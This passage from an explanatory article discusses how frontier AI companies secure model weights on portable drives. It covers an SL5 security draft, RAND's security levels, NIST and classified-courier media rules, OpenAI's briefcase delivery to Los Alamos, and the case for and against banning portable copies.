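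The draft requires physical protection, such as a hardened pipe with an alarm, for any cable that carries Weight Enclave traffic out of the secure area, even if the traffic is encrypted. It also allows protected weights to be stored only in "Red Zones", rooms built to US intelligence standards. A drive on its way between two buildings has neither kind of protection, and the draft does not explain what should replace them.

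Its rule on dual authorisation is more useful. Two authorised people must approve certain sensitive actions. Each company defines these actions, with particular attention to the protected models and their keys. For operations on weights, which would almost certainly include copying them to a drive, at least one of the two people must be a custodian with the highest of five internal clearance levels. The company should enforce the rule with technology, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone.

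Two people must also be present in a Red Zone at all times, so nobody should be able to copy weights to a drive there unobserved. The draft does not extend this rule to transport. A company that wants the same protection during transport needs to send two couriers or ensure that a single courier can't get the key.

Version 0.1 has these gaps in handling because it covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and new chips. Thiergart and colleagues say that SL5 will also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards, and they plan to add these in later versions.

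### Training a model in several places

The rule on physical media is harder to follow for models still in training than for frozen ones. When several data centres train one model together, they must keep exchanging gradients, the numbers that show how to adjust each weight. A full set of gradients has one number for every weight, so it can be about as large as the model, and the exchange normally happens far too often for couriers to carry the data.

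Thiergart and colleagues speculate that sites could get around this by training separately and exchanging gradients by drive once a day. Two sites that each send one drive a day would make 730 journeys a year, whereas a frozen model needs to make the journey only once. If each journey had a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a drive, the chance of losing at least one in a year of daily exchanges would be about 7%.

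The draft leaves this question open and acknowledges that training across distant sites may be impossible under the rule. The alternative is a fast network connection, but the draft's developers are unsure whether even several encryption devices in a row could protect a long cable against the most capable states. They have invited evidence on this point, which they say could change the requirements, so a later version might require fewer drives.

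### What government rules add

The draft builds on SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which has a whole group of controls for storage media. They permit portable drives but leave many details to the organisation:

| Control | What the organisation must do | What this could mean for a drive of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Access (MP-2) | Restrict the media to authorised people | Keep a list of who may handle each drive |
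| Marking (MP-3) | Label the media with any limits on handling | Use a number that means nothing to a thief |
| Storage (MP-4) | Control and protect the media until their destruction or erasure | Keep the drive in a safe, and keep the key elsewhere |
| Transport (MP-5) | Protect the media outside secure areas, account for them and record each journey | Use a named courier, and have both ends sign for the drive |
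| Erasure (MP-6) | Erase the media before disposal, release or reuse | Destroy the key, then purge or destroy the drive |
| Use (MP-7) | Restrict or ban chosen types of media, and ban portable drives with no identifiable owner | Let the computers accept only numbered, approved drives |

Under the last control, a company can block every USB device by default and approve the few drives it needs for planned transfers.

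US rules for classified information are stricter. The federal regulation 32 CFR Part 2001 requires anyone sending classified material out of a building to enclose it in two layers that hide the contents and show signs of tampering. The inner layer carries the classification so that the recipient knows how to handle the drive. The outer layer must not reveal that the contents are classified, because a thief at the airport could see it. If a person carries the material by hand, a locked briefcase can serve as the outer layer.

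The courier must keep the material under constant protection and take it directly to the recipient. Top Secret material must pass directly between authorised people, travel with an approved courier, or be sent over an approved secure network. It may not go by post or commercial carrier.

These rules don't apply to a private company's weights unless the government has classified them. They are still a good guide, because RAND asks at SL5 for protection equivalent to that of the most sensitive US intelligence. The government lets couriers carry such secrets, which suggests that even that level of protection doesn't require a complete ban on portable media. But a stolen model can keep doing new work for the thief, whereas a stolen document usually reveals only what is written in it. This is a reason to encrypt the weights strongly as well as use couriers and briefcases.

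A drive may also have to stay at a classified site permanently, because the site will normally treat it as classified once someone has connected it to a classified computer. A developer should therefore give each delivery its own data key and not expect to get the drive back.

### What AI companies have made public

OpenAI's delivery to Los Alamos is still the clearest public example of a leading company moving weights by hand. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on the Venado supercomputer. The delivery in locked briefcases that Vox described followed in May.

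According to extracts from the article posted by van der Weij, researchers first used the model for a wide range of science, and Venado moved to a secure network in August for weapons research. So the weights seem to have arrived before the computer joined the classified network that Los Alamos National Laboratory mentioned later that month. To copy the method, another company would also need to know who held the keys and what happened to the drives afterwards.

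RAND lists installation at another organisation's site as one of five settings in which weights need protection, but from SL4 it forbids giving third parties any access to the weights. Its solution at SL5 is to deliver the model inside the special hardware module. Until someone builds that module, a company that wants to serve an isolated customer has to depart from RAND's benchmark or turn the customer down.

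Other companies have published general commitments that affect drives indirectly. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that two people must authorise access to its weights and that it was limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. The speed limits, which it called preliminary, cover network traffic, so drives need a separate rule. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, updated in February 2025, recommends security roughly in line with RAND's levels, starting at SL2, for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. If the company followed SL2 strictly, it would keep those weights only on servers.

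A company's public silence about removable media is weak evidence of its practice. For SL4, RAND advises companies to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, so a careful company might well have strict rules without publishing them.

Some evidence suggests that practice has lagged behind the benchmarks. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), the SL5 draft's first author, said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become less common. She estimated that most leading companies were completing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while some were well below that. A company with weights on laptops would fail one of SL2's basic rules. Her estimate was informal and is now more than 18 months old, but she was well placed to make it because she worked with security staff across the industry.

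### Should companies ban portable copies?

The best argument for a ban is that it is simple to enforce. If no drive may ever hold weights, a guard who finds one that does knows something is wrong, and technicians can remove the ports. Once a company approves some drives, a thief can steal one or make an unauthorised copy look like an approved one. Approved drives also give staff a reason to keep a working port on the most sensitive machines, and malware can enter through it.

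A ban also has drawbacks. Data can leave a computer that is isolated from every network only if someone carries it out. Replacing the drive with a long-distance cable lets attackers probe the connection at any time from another country, whereas stealing a drive requires someone to be in the right place at the right time. A ban can also make it harder to keep a backup that no intruder can delete. Thiergart and colleagues also aim to keep the weights available, so there is more reason to allow an offline copy in their draft than in RAND's benchmarks.

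Permission to put weights on portable media should depend on whether a server could do the same job. A researcher who wants to work at home can use the model through a controlled connection, so a personal copy adds risk for little benefit and a ban makes sense. That kind of connection can't replace a delivery to an isolated site. Backups need portable media only in some cases. A company with two secure buildings could keep the second copy on an isolated server or in a tape library and not move it again. A smaller company with one building may have nowhere to put a second copy except on a drive in a vault elsewhere.

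Such a drive would still violate the literal wording of SL2, even if it never left the vault. RAND says its benchmarks should inform security teams' decisions, not replace them, so a company could justify the exception. The company should then hold the drive to the conditions that SL3 sets for any other full copy: senior approval, an inventory entry, and a guarantee that nobody can open it alone.
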